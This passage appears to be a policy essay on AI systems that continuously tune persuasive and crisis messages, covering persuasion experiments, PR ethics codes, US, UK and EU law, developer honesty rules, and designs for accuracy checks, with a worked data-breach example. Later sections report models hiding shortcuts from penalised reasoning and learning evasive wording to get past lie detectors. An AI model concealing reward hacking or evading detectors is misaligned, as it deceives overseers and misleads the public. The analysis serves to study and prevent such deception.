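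The 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy in experiments, not in the text conversations that campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly hold with the public. Some AI models in the experiments were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less so. A campaign's chatbot could therefore mislead voters more or less than its volunteers would, depending on which model the campaign uses and what instructions it gives the model.

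Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested how voters might react to a newer campaign chatbot. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults chatted with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra about one of 60 issues where the earlier experiments had found strong effects. The model had the same instructions to persuade with facts and to hide that it was trying to persuade. It made about two checkable claims per message, nearly three times the average in the earlier study, and moved people's opinions by 12.6 points.

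Some participants saw the content prominently labeled as AI-generated. The label made practically no difference, probably because almost everyone already knew they were talking to an AI. Others saw both the label and the model's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose. For them, the effect fell by half, to 6.3 points.

These people behaved more like the wary customer in Hoffmann and colleagues' model, who takes into account that the seller chooses what to show her. They argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative. But people who know that a chatbot is meant to persuade them can't tell from that alone which of its claims are false, so they may also have discounted the true ones.

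## What professional codes and advertising law require, and where continuous tuning gets past them

The company in the breach case could not defend its announcement by showing that every sentence was true, because public-relations codes and advertising law have condemned misleading impressions for decades. But the people who wrote these rules assumed that a message has an author with beliefs, a text that stays the same after approval, and a reviewer who reads it. None of these assumptions may hold for a system that keeps rewriting its messages.

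### What the public-relations codes require

The Public Relations Society of America (PRSA) has had a code since 1950. The current text, in PRSA's *Ethics for an Evolving Profession*, requires members to be honest and accurate in all communications, investigate whether the information they release for a client is true, and correct errors promptly. One of its examples of misconduct is "lying by omission", in which a practitioner knowingly withholds financial information and so gives a misleading picture of a company's performance. Another is declaring a client's product safe without disclosing evidence to the contrary. By these standards, a member could not tell customers about the encrypted passwords and knowingly leave out the stolen addresses.

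The Chartered Institute of Public Relations (CIPR), the UK's professional body, is less specific. In its *Appendix A*, members agree to deal honestly and fairly with the public, and the examples of good practice include checking information for accuracy before sending it out. The clearest rule on omission is in a separate standard for lobbyists, who may not deliberately leave out or obscure information if this could create a misleading impression. They should also be clear about what they don't know to be true. A breach announcement is not lobbying, so only the general duty of honesty would cover it.

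The general assembly of the Global Alliance, an international federation of public relations associations, adopted a common code in May 2026, according to the federation's *Ethics Guidelines*. One of the code's 16 principles is "honesty, truth and fact-based communication".

All three bodies accept that their members take sides. PRSA and the Global Alliance both describe practitioners as "responsible advocates" who bring their clients' facts and viewpoints into public debate. An advocate may choose what to emphasise, so the company can mention the encrypted passwords first. But the choice of facts becomes deceptive when it leaves people with a false impression.

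This line is harder to apply when confidentiality is involved. PRSA members must also protect their clients' confidential information, and the company may have a good reason not to tell attackers which system is still open. It could honestly write that repairs continue without naming the system, but suggesting that they are complete would be dishonest.

### The TARES test

Baker and Martinson (2001), in *The TARES Test*, gave persuaders a way to judge a particular message. The name comes from the initials of its five principles:

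- *Truthfulness* of the message: does it create a false impression, even by selecting true information?
- *Authenticity* of the persuader: does he believe in what he is promoting, and would he recommend it to people he loves?
- *Respect* for the person he is persuading: does the message leave her free to make an informed choice?
- *Equity* of the appeal: is it fair to people who know less than the persuader?
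- *Social responsibility*: does it serve the common good?

Truthfulness here requires more than literal truth. Baker and Martinson describe a conglomerate whose annual report opened by showing that earnings per share were as good as management had predicted. Readers learned only from the fine print and tables at the back that earnings had fallen sharply. The report contained the bad news but would fail the test, as would a breach announcement that didn't mention the stolen addresses until its last paragraph.

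They also borrow a "test of publicity" from the philosopher Sissela Bok, which says a persuader should be willing to defend the message to a representative audience. Bok argued that people find it too easy to justify themselves to their own consciences. In the invented example, the company would have to explain to its customers why it rejected 16 plain drafts and sent them an overstated one.

Much of the test depends on what the persuader thinks. One of its questions is whether the message leads people to believe something he doesn't. A press officer can answer that about a statement she wrote, but nobody can answer it about a variant that no one has read. Sincerity isn't enough, since a manager who believes the repairs went well may still approve an announcement that exaggerates their success.

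Baker and Martinson's more basic argument still applies to an automated system. They blame unethical persuasion on a confusion of means and ends, in which practitioners treat sales or a better image as the final goal and forget the audience's interests. They also think that practitioners and their teachers spend too much time on individual misdeeds and too little on the working culture that makes them common. A reward based only on outcomes builds in the same confusion of means and ends, because it gives the audience's interests no weight.

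### The guidance on AI

Professional bodies have also written guidance on AI. The Global Alliance's board approved its first AI principles in April 2024. The 2025 version, the seven-principle Venice Pledge, makes practitioners and their organisations responsible for the AI-assisted work they publish, including for fact-checking it (Global Alliance, 2025). But the pledge adds the condition "when duly empowered", and a press officer who can't inspect or stop the marketing department's software might reasonably say she doesn't meet it.

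In November, the Global Alliance (2026) approved a revision that added the word "traceability" to its 2025 definition of responsible AI. If the company could trace each announcement to its source and approval, it could find out which customers it had misled.

The national bodies have published more practical advice. PRSA's 2025 guide accepts a press release drafted by AI if it is accurate, it follows the code and a person has reviewed it, according to PRNEWS's *PRSA Updates AI Ethics Guidelines for 2025*. CIPR (2026) published a guide in June with a checklist for reviewing AI output and questions to ask before publication. In July, PRSA published an advisory on AI agents. Minnesota PRSA describes it as a response to AI moving from generating content to acting autonomously.

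*AI Guardrails That Protect Trust Without Slowing Communications* (Tsipursky, 2026) gives the most concrete advice on review. Tsipursky argues that "check the output" is too vague an instruction, and that an organisation should name the reviewer, the source of truth, and the questions the reviewer must answer before release. In a crisis, he says, the reviewer should compare the draft with the incident log, the legal advice, the approved facts and the leadership's latest decision.

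That procedure would catch most of the distortions in the breach case, including the omissions, but it would be far too slow for a system like Braze's, which tests tens of thousands of combinations. Tsipursky would prohibit publishing without human review, so an organisation that followed his rule would have to send far fewer variants or stop updating them live.

Practice seems to be moving the other way. The PRCA, a UK-based trade association, describes AI in its green paper as already embedded in writing content and optimising campaigns. *Reimagining Tomorrow 2026* (2026), Global Alliance's survey of the profession, concludes that AI agents are arriving too fast for governance to keep up and that accountability remains diffuse.

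### How far the associations enforce their codes

PRSA tried to enforce its code for about 50 years. Michael Cherenson, its chair in 2009, wrote on the PRSA blog that its ethics board investigated 232 cases in that time and brought formal sanctions in four, or fewer than 2%. PRSA kept the cases confidential, so it's unclear how many of the other members investigated had broken the code. Another PRSA post mentions only one member whom the society forced out, a man with a felony conviction who resigned before the board could ask him to leave.

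PRSA stopped enforcing its code in the late 1990s, and the code now states that emphasis on enforcement "has been eliminated". PRSA can still expel members, but only after a government agency has sanctioned them or a court has convicted them. Cherenson explained that practitioners need no licence and that people who felt wrongly accused might sue. Steven Silvers, a member for 23 years, replied that most people in the industry thought the code irrelevant, if they knew about it at all.

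British associations have kept disciplinary procedures. CIPR members agree to follow its code when they join and at each renewal, and a panel considers complaints against them. Vuelio's *Global PR associations agree new ethics code* reports that the head of the PRCA said in 2018 that it had expelled one of its best-known members for an ethics breach less than a year before. The firm was Bell Pottinger, which had run a campaign that inflamed racial tension in South Africa, and it collapsed within days. Expulsion can therefore damage a firm, at least when the scandal is already public. A breach announcement would not lead to a complaint if nobody noticed that it was misleading.

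The Global Alliance leaves enforcement to its member associations and notes that many prefer education. These codes apply only to people in the associations, so they may not cover the engineer who sets the reward or the marketer who starts the test.

### US advertising law, step by step

The law reaches those people's employers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, enforces a ban on deceptive practices in commerce, and it explained its approach in policy statements in 1983 and 1984. It works through roughly these questions:

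1. What does the message claim? This includes anything it implies or leaves out.
2. Would it be likely to mislead customers who are behaving reasonably? The FTC judges the net impression of the whole message, so a correction in the small print may not rescue a misleading headline. If the sender aimed the message at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.
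3. Is the claim material? A claim is material if it is likely to affect what people buy or do.
4. Did the advertiser have a reasonable basis for its factual claims before it published them? How much evidence it needs depends on the claim, the product and the harm a mistake could cause. Evidence that turns up later doesn't make up for having none at the time.
5. Is the claim just puffery, meaning obvious exaggeration or vague praise that ordinary customers don't take seriously? If so, the FTC generally leaves it alone.

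Baker and Martinson describe a case that depended on the second question. ITT Continental Baking advertised that its Profile bread had fewer calories than other breads, implying that people could lose weight by eating it. Profile had as many calories per ounce as the others, but the company cut it into thinner slices. The FTC ordered the company to correct the false impression.

Pizza Hut's lawsuit against Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." illustrates both puffery and materiality. In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the slogan alone was puffery, but that it became a misleading factual claim when Papa John's used it alongside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not proved that the claim affected what people bought.

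The FTC doesn't have to prove that the sender meant to deceive anyone, and it can act if a significant minority of reasonable customers would take away a false meaning. This makes the standard easy to apply to automated systems, because nobody has to settle what a language model believes or intends. The agency's powers also extend to statements to customers outside advertisements, so a breach announcement that falsely implied the company had repaired every system could be deceptive, especially if customers relied on it when deciding whether to keep using the service.

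The allowance for puffery gives a tuned system a way around fact-checking. If a fact checker rejects every unsupported claim about repairs, the system can still say "we take your security extremely seriously", which needs no evidence if the FTC treats it as puffery. But the FTC has treated companies' promises of reasonable data security as factual claims, so not every assurance about security counts as puffery.

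The penalties for a first offence are often mild. The FTC usually begins with an order to stop, and it can seek fines of more than $50,000 per violation if the company breaks that order or certain rules. In 2021 the Supreme Court removed the power the FTC had most often used to win money back for customers.

### The UK advertising code

The UK's code for non-broadcast advertising has similar rules. Advertisements must not mislead by what they state or leave out, and the code allows obvious exaggeration as long as it doesn't mislead. Advertisers must hold documentary evidence for a factual claim before publishing it. The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which the industry funds, can investigate after a single complaint and ask the advertiser for the evidence.

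The ASA can't fine anyone. It publishes its rulings, asks media owners to refuse the advertisement, and refers persistent offenders to the authorities. Under a separate consumer law, the Competition and Markets Authority has been able since April 2025 to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

The code also exempts press releases and other public-relations material. If the breached company put a misleading claim about repairs in an advertisement, the ASA could rule on it. If the same claim appeared in a press release, general consumer law would apply, and so would CIPR's code if the writer was a member.

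Many national advertising codes draw on the International Chamber of Commerce's code. In March 2026, the chamber published guidance on applying that code to AI, according to Osborne Clarke (2026).

### Why political advertising largely escapes

In both countries, political campaigns can make claims that would break advertising rules if a shampoo company made them. Campaigns are also among the heaviest users of message testing.

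In the United States, the FTC's rules cover commerce, and the Constitution gives political speech its strongest protection. The Supreme Court held in 2012 that a statement doesn't lose protection just because it is false. Federal appeals courts then struck down laws against false campaign statements in Minnesota and Ohio. Judges worried that officials would decide political truth during an election, and that opponents would file complaints to hurt rival campaigns. Broadcasters may not censor candidates' own advertisements, even false ones.

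A politician who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. If a model invented the claim and it was selected by its score, the politician would have to prove what someone on the campaign knew about a variant that perhaps nobody there had read.

The UK advertising code exempts claims whose main purpose is to influence voters. The industry adopted this exemption in 1999, after the parties failed to agree on a code and amid concerns about free speech and rulings that would come after polling day. The law bans paid political advertising on television and radio. It also bans false statements of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, and in 2010 the Labour MP Phil Woolas lost his seat for breaking that rule. But that rule doesn't cover false statements about policy, such as what a tax costs or how long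 hospital patients wait.

### What the EU has added

The EU's regulation on political advertising has applied since 10 October 2025. Political advertisements must carry a label and a notice that identifies who paid, how much, and whether the advertiser targeted particular people. Online advertisers may use personal data for targeting only if people gave the data themselves and explicitly consented to this use. Companies involved in the advertising must keep certain records for seven years. The regulation doesn't require the advertisements' claims to be true. Meta and Google stopped selling political advertising in the EU before the regulation took effect.

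The EU's AI Act comes closer to addressing the problem. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions in ways likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system may learn such techniques without its developer intending it. The ban could therefore cover a model tuned on audience reactions, but only if the harm is significant enough. A mildly overstated breach announcement might not meet that threshold.

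The Act's transparency duties, which took effect on 2 August 2026, concern a text's origin. They require people to disclose that AI generated a text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The Act also classes systems meant to influence how people vote as high-risk, which brings duties such as risk management and record-keeping. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone those duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

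So a campaign in the EU has to identify itself and may have to disclose its use of AI, but it can still tune a misleading policy claim to audience reaction. Disclosure may weaken such a claim, as it did when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr showed people a chatbot's instructions. But a label that names the sponsor reveals much less than those instructions did.

### The rules AI developers set for their models

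AI developers also have rules on honesty, and these apply before anyone outside the company sees a draft. Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, a model should not mislead the user by stating something untrue or by withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding.

For the breach announcement, the user is the marketer who asked for the drafts. She supplied the four facts and knows about the unrepaired system, so a draft that omits it would mislead only the customers, who aren't part of the conversation.

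The Model Spec's rule on politics permits general persuasive political content, even if it may be misleading, but not content that exploits the characteristics of a particular person or group to manipulate them. A tuning system can get around this rule by separating writing from targeting. The model writes 20 permitted general appeals, and a bandit algorithm then learns which kind of voter each one works on. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 are stricter and prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, but OpenAI would have to detect the customers who do it anyway.

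In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the intended character of its Claude models. It says Claude should not create false impressions, even with technically true statements or selective framing. But this standard applies only to sincere assertions, so persuasive text that Claude writes at a user's request doesn't count as lying.

The constitution protects audiences through a different rule, which lists not harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of the people Claude works for among the standards of a conscientious professional. Claude should therefore object if someone asks it to convince customers that every system is safe when one is not. But it can only apply this rule if it recognises the deception. If the marketer leaves the unrepaired system out of the brief, Claude can't know that the announcement omits it. And if Claude writes 19 fair drafts and one slightly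 rosy one, the deception comes mostly from the later choice among them, which Claude doesn't make or see.

### Following one message through the rules

The table takes the breach announcement from briefing to correction. At each stage, an existing rule relies on something that continuous tuning may remove.

| Stage | Rule | What the rule assumes | How tuning defeats the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
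| Briefing | PRSA members investigate whether their information is true | The person who checked the facts also guides the writing | The facts enter once, and later rounds start from the last winning text |
| Drafting | Under the TARES test, persuaders don't lead people to believe what they themselves do not | An author with beliefs | A model writes the drafts, and nobody may hold the belief a draft conveys |
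| Testing | US law judges the net impression | Someone finds out what readers understood | The test records reassurance or clicks |
| Selection | Codes forbid knowingly misleading the public | A person chooses the message and could explain why | A score chooses it |
| Approval | AI guidance calls for human review, and advertising rules for evidence before publication | A fixed text that somebody reads | There are thousands of variants, and the wording changes after approval |
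| Correction | PRSA members promptly correct errors | Someone notices the error and a record shows who received it | Each version soon disappears, and few customers receive the same one |

The company could easily discover the problem during testing. Courts and regulators use surveys to find out what an advertisement implies, and a company that tests every message already has readers to survey. It could ask them whether all the systems are repaired. But if half of them wrongly said yes, the company would have evidence that its own announcement misleads people, so a company worried about lawsuits might prefer to ask only how reassured they feel.

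Selection is the stage with the fewest rules of its own. The codes mainly address people who release information, and PRSA's example of lying by omission involves someone who "knowingly" holds it back. If a manager reads 20 drafts and picks the one without the bad news, an ethics panel could question her decision. If software picks the same draft because it scored slightly higher than the next best, the announcement is identical, but nobody has knowingly omitted anything. The panel could still hold her responsible under the codes for failing to check, but that is a lesser charge.

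Approval fails in a less obvious way when the company keeps proper evidence. The company may have proof that it encrypted every password, and approve the sentence "We encrypted every password." After several rounds of tuning, this becomes "Your passwords are safe", which encryption can't guarantee. The evidence is still accurate, but it doesn't support the new claim. The rule on evidence covers that claim too, so the company has broken it, perhaps without anyone noticing that the claim has changed.

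To correct a misleading announcement, the company needs to know who received it. Suppose the 40,000 customers received 500 versions, and 15 implied that repairs were complete. If every version went to the same number of people, 1,200 customers need a correction. If a bandit algorithm favoured those 15 because they scored well, the number could be many times higher. Without a record of who received which version, the company can only write to all 40,000, and it may hesitate to alarm customers who received an accurate version.

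### The sender is already responsible

An organisation is generally liable for the messages it sends, whatever tool it used to write them. Business Reporter's *AI can do the work it cannot be accountable for the result* describes a 2024 case in which Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for itself, and a Canadian tribunal rejected the argument. In the United States, the FTC's test for deception has never depended on the author's intention, so it doesn't help a company to point out that a model wrote the text.

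Regulators have been less willing to hold the maker of the tool responsible. In 2024 the FTC acted against Rytr, whose AI writing service could produce customer reviews with details the user had never supplied. The agency set its order aside in December 2025 after deciding that the complaint did not show a violation. This leaves most of the responsibility with senders, which gives them a reason to check their messages.

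The strength of that reason depends on whether anyone finds out. The Air Canada customer, Jake Moffatt, had asked the chatbot about fares for bereaved relatives. He learned that its answer was wrong when the airline refused him a refund, and he had a screenshot of the answer. The tribunal awarded him about C$800. Few customers in the breach case would have such a clear sign of error or a record of what they were told, and each would have to guess that other people had received a franker version. A large penalty deters little if the chance of detection is tiny, as with the later loss in the earlier calculation of when overstatement is worthwhile.

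The reply also fails for most political messages, because a campaign can't be liable under a truth rule that doesn't exist.

Continuous tuning could help enforcers, because the software often records every variant and its score, which a traditional press office never did. An investigator with those logs could see that the software tried 30 wordings that mentioned the unrepaired system and dropped all of them because readers felt less reassured. That would be far better evidence than a press officer's memory of a meeting. But US law has no general requirement that advertisers keep every version of a message. The FTC often includes record-keeping requirements in its orders, but those apply only to companies it has already pursued.

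## How to write an accuracy requirement that holds

A company can add an accuracy requirement at four points in the loop that tunes its announcements. It can tell the model to be truthful, check each draft's claims before anyone reads it, subtract a penalty from the score of a misleading draft, or refuse to send any draft that misleads readers by more than a set amount, whatever its score.

| Design | What it catches | How it fails |
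|---|---|---|
| An instruction to be truthful | Some careless mistakes | Its effect varies between models and fades under training |
| A filter that checks each claim against a record | Invented facts and wrong figures | It passes most omissions and misleading implications |
| A penalty subtracted from the reward | Whatever its detector recognises | A large enough gain in approval outweighs it, and the model may learn to avoid the detector |
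| A limit that no score can outweigh | Any measured false belief above the tolerance | It misses beliefs that nobody asks about, and testing is expensive |

### Telling the model to be truthful

An instruction to be truthful is easy to add, but its effect is hard to predict. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models play a seller who wants a buyer to visit a house. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how far it misled the simulated buyer. A version of Google's Gemma scored 0.48 with ordinary instructions and 0.33 when told to be truthful. The truthfulness instruction made a much larger Llama model more misleading, raising its score from 0.67 to 0.75.

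The training reward can also weaken the instruction. In the Old Bailey games, Wei and colleagues found that the effect of written rules faded once training rewarded only persuasion.

### Checking each claim against a record

A claims record is a list of the facts a message may rely on, each with its evidence. A filter splits a draft into claims, looks each one up in the record, and rejects the draft if any claim lacks support. Advertisers need something like this record anyway, because the law requires them to have evidence before they publish.

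Filters work best on precise claims. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, describes VeriFin, which uses an automated logic solver to check financial claims against companies' filed data. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while rival systems accepted between 6 and 92. A similar filter would reliably stop a breach announcement that gave the wrong number of stolen records.

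Splitting a text into claims can change what they mean. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) points out that considering a claim's context can change the verdict on it. Suppose a paragraph about the company's login system ends with "We have finished the repairs". The sentence is true in that paragraph, but a filter that checks it alone would treat it as covering every system and reject it.

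Even splitting a text perfectly into claims doesn't help when every claim is true but the whole misleads. *SoK* accepts this as a limit on formal checking, because readers infer more than the sentences state. The limit probably matters more when a model is tuned to approval, since Liang and colleagues found that training on human feedback notably increased paltering, which is misleading people with true statements.

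Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, measured what a filter would let through. They wrote 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against it. They tested 12 models or settings, each of which summarised the six facts twice, once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as getting more people to enrol.

The goal hardly affected which facts the models included. At worst, the balance between good and bad facts shifted by about a tenth of one fact. But every model moved good facts earlier and worded the facts more favourably. With reasoning switched on, DeepSeek v4 moved good facts ahead of bad ones in a net 17% of pairs. A maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900", which a filter would accept because the figure is right. These scores measure the summaries, not how far they would mislead readers.

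### Looking for what is missing

A filter can catch some omissions if the record marks certain facts as required. *Reasoning About the Unsaid* (2025) identifies eight kinds of omission in news reports, including missing background, comparisons, consequences, responsibility and severity. These categories can help a company draw up its list of required facts. For the breach, "consequences" would add a fifth fact, that thieves with a customer's address can send her convincing scam letters.

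A model can also compare a short message with the full story. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had language models describe what a reader would conclude from a news preview alone (a headline and a picture) and from the whole article. If the two conclusions differed substantially, the researchers labelled the preview misleading, even if it was factually correct.

They then tested how well other models could spot the misleading previews.

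| Model | Misleading previews caught | Fair previews wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 8 billion weights | 42% | 5% |
| The same size, with step-by-step reasoning | 71% | 32% |
| Qwen, 235 billion weights | 76% | 4% |
| 8 billion weights, trained to compare the two interpretations | 88% | 16% |

The trained model did well, but the researchers had kept only previews on which two other AI models agreed, so borderline cases would be harder. *RCMN* (2026) reports a similar weakness in tests on public statements. Models could often tell how readers would probably interpret a statement, but were much less reliable at identifying how it misled readers when the answer depended on missing information. The paper recommends such checks for a first look, not as a replacement for a full review.

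### Asking readers what they now believe

A belief test measures the result directly. It has four steps:

1. Before anyone sees the drafts, someone writes factual questions with known answers, such as "Has the company repaired every affected system?"
2. The company randomly divides readers into groups. One group reads the message, one reads nothing beyond the news that a breach happened, and one reads a full plain account.
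3. Everyone answers the questions, with "don't know" as an option.
4. The company compares how many people in each group hold each false belief.

Unlike GovTech Singapore's comprehension tests, this one judges readers' answers against the facts.

Suppose message A says, "After we detected the theft, we repaired affected systems", and message B says, "We have repaired every affected system but one." A raises readers' reassurance by 12 points on a 100-point scale, and B raises it by 8. Among people who read neither message, 20% wrongly believe that the company has repaired every affected system, compared with 45% of those who read A and 12% of those who read B.

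A company that looked only at reassurance would send message A. Message A fails the belief test even though its sentence is literally true. A misleading order of facts or vague praise would also fail if it led people to the same conclusion.

Comparing a message's readers with people who read nothing shows whether the message creates false beliefs, but measuring the effect of an omission requires a comparison with people who read the full account. Suppose 20% of people who read nothing wrongly believe that the company has finished its repairs, and the figure is the same among readers of message C, which doesn't mention repairs. C looks harmless compared with no message. But if only 5% of people hold the false belief after reading the full account, C has left 15% of its readers with a mistake that the company could have corrected.

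### Training a model on belief accuracy

Abdulhai and colleagues built a measure of this kind, which they call belief misalignment. The house in their exercise has five features, and the buyer has a belief about each one. The measure compares the buyer's total distance from the truth before and after the conversation:

belief misalignment = (distance after − distance before) / number of messages from the seller

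Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the company encrypted her address and a 50% chance that it has repaired every system. Both claims are false, so her distance from the truth is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If an announcement raises these probabilities to 60% and 90%, the distance becomes 1.5, and the misalignment is the increase of 0.5. An announcement that leaves both at 50% scores zero, so this measure doesn't penalise silence.

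The researchers asked 20 people to rate 60 conversations from four tasks for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.79, compared with 0.61 for a count of false statements. A measure of how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction correlated at 0.74, and 60 conversations are too few to show whether it or belief misalignment is better.

They then trained an 8-billion-weight Llama model on the house task, using several methods. In this table, both scores run from 0 to 1.

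| Model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction-tuned Llama | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Trained to imitate filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained by preference learning for task success alone | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Trained by RL to reduce misalignment | 0.40 | 0.11 |

RL cut misalignment by 77.6% compared with the ordinary model. Success fell by about a quarter, though Abdulhai and colleagues say there was no significant sacrifice in performance. Honesty may not have caused the drop, because the model trained only to succeed, by a different method, also scored 0.40. Imitating filtered conversations removed about half of the misalignment with almost no loss of success.

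Language models played the buyer and did the scoring, and the training covered only house sales. The results show that a model can learn to leave a simulated listener with more accurate beliefs. Finding out whether the same training would help real customers would require testing people's beliefs.

### Why a penalty can be outweighed

Once a company has measured false beliefs, it can subtract them from the score:

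score = gain in reassurance − *w* × rise in false belief

The weight *w* sets how much a misleading effect lowers a message's score. Message A scores 12 − 25*w*, because it raises the false belief by 25 percentage points. Message B scores 8 + 8*w*, because it lowers the false belief by 8 points. A therefore scores higher when *w* is below 4/33, or about 0.12. At that weight, one extra point of reassurance offsets about eight more readers in every hundred holding the false belief.

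The company could set *w* at 0.2, which gives A a score of 7 and B a score of 9.6. But the model keeps writing new drafts, and the right weight depends on the ones it hasn't written yet. If a new draft raises reassurance by 20 points and the false belief by 40, it scores 12, more than either A or B.

A very large weight would stop nearly every such trade, but it would also magnify measurement error. If *w* were 10, a chance difference of one percentage point in false belief would cancel 10 points of reassurance, so the company would mostly be choosing drafts by luck.

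*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI systems that argue before a judge. Rewarding accurate reports and penalizing inaccurate ones is not enough in general, because a debater with another goal may gain more from misreporting than it loses. Still, Wei and colleagues' penalty cut misleading tactics by more than half, so a penalty can be worth having.

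### When a penalty hides the problem

A penalty's effect also depends on what its detector can pick up. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report that Cheng (2026) quotes on the forum LessWrong, analyses a training run that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The pressure acted like a penalty for mentioning shortcuts, which are ways to earn the reward without properly doing the task.

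During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, but features that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

This was a small run, and no Google product came from it. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so pressure on the reasoning likely caused them to disappear in this one.

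A company that penalised suspicious wording in its announcements could get a similar result. If its checker flagged "fully repaired", the model might switch to "repairs are on track". The checker would flag fewer drafts and the manager would see an improvement, but readers would still believe that their data were safe. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) found that models can learn careful wording that gets past a detector. It recommends using a highly accurate detector and keeping the model close to an honest reference model.

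A penalty on false beliefs is harder to escape than one on words, since any wording that creates the belief raises the penalty. But the model could still learn to mislead people about things the questions don't cover. If every question is about repairs, the model might falsely imply that the company had encrypted the addresses. The company should keep some questions out of training and use them only in the final test.

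### Setting a limit

When the accuracy requirement is a limit, the company first rejects every message that misleads too much, then picks the most reassuring of the rest. Wei and colleagues also use a limit when they define aligned persuasion as the greatest change in belief that still meets a minimum standard of conduct, although they trained their models with a penalty instead.

For the breach, the company might set two limits on each false belief:

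- A message may not raise it by more than 5 percentage points compared with no message.
- A message may not leave it more than 10 points higher than the full plain account does.

Message A fails both limits. B passes both, at 8 points below the group that read nothing and 7 points above the group that read everything. C passes the first limit but fails the second. A's extra reassurance does not make up for failing the limits, and neither would a larger gain from a later draft.

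Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, show how to build a limit into training. Their method works as follows:

1. Divide the data into a training part and a test part.
2. Train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its estimated harm within a limit that is deliberately stricter than necessary.
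3. Measure the harm on the test data, and calculate an upper bound that the true average is unlikely to exceed.
4. Release the model only if this upper bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The upper bound is

average harm + *t* × *s* / √*m*

where *s* is the standard deviation of the harm scores, *m* is the number of test cases and *t* depends on how confident the user wants to be. With few cases or widely scattered scores, the bound is high and the model fails. The user can then keep the previous model.

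Chittepu and colleagues proved that, under their assumptions, the method releases a model that breaks the limit no more often than the user allows. They tested it on three models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. The guarantee covers average harm, as scored by another AI model, so it would miss harm that the scoring model fails to detect or that falls on a few people.

*On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) set out the general framework for methods of this kind and described its authors' earlier algorithms for digital marketing. These algorithms let a marketer guarantee, with a chosen probability, that results would not fall below a set level. They put no other limit on behaviour, so they protected the marketer's returns but not the audience.

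### Who has to prove what

A limit is weak if a message passes whenever the test finds no statistically significant harm. Suppose a message raises the share of readers who hold a false belief from 20% to 25%. With 100 readers in each group, the test would detect the rise only about 13% of the time. A company could get nearly any message through by testing on very few people.

Chittepu and colleagues' rule reverses this by requiring the sender to show that the harm is small. In the belief test, the top of the confidence range for the rise in the false belief must be below 5 points. A message with no effect on the false belief would need about 790 readers per group to have an 80% chance of passing. Message B would need only about 100, because it makes beliefs more accurate and is therefore far from the limit.

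Showing that B is close enough to the full plain account takes more people, about 1,050 per group, because B is only 3 points inside that limit. A clearer draft would need fewer people, so the company saves money on testing by writing announcements that inform people well.

The readers in the test also need protection. In live tuning they are real customers, and a limit on the final message doesn't protect those who saw the rejected ones. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) presents a training method that, with high probability, keeps every version of the model it tries within the limit, including the final one. A simpler precaution is to test drafts on paid volunteers and tell them the facts afterwards.

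### Testing when there are too many variants

A test needs about 1,090 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% at the usual 5% significance level. If the company had 500 versions of its announcement, it would need 545,000 readers, plus a comparison group, but only 40,000 customers lost their records. Testing the 53,475 combinations in Braze's webinar campaign would take about 58 million people.

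Detecting a large effect takes far fewer people. About 50 per group are enough to detect message A's rise from 20% to 45%. A company could therefore screen many versions quickly for serious problems, but it can't measure small effects in all of them.

One way to save money is to show each test reader a version chosen at random, in proportion to how many customers receive it. This estimates the average effect of the whole campaign, but it dilutes the effect of a few bad versions. If 15 of the 500 versions mislead as badly as A, and every version goes to the same number of people, the average false belief rises by only 0.75 points. Detecting that would take about 45,000 readers per group. Testers would detect the problem much sooner if a bandit algorithm started favouring those 15.

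The company can also rank its drafts by how reassuring they are, give the top one a belief test, and move to the next only if that one fails. In the earlier example of 20 drafts, the top scorer stuck to the facts 61% of the time, so one or two tests would usually be enough.

If the company keeps testing drafts until one passes, that draft may have passed by luck. Suppose 20 drafts each mislead people exactly as much as the limit allows, and each has a 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is then about 64%. To keep the overall risk at 5%, the company could limit each draft to a 0.25% chance of passing, but this raises the number of readers needed to test a harmless message from about 790 to 1,700 per group. Every retest also needs new readers, and the company has to count the failed tests.

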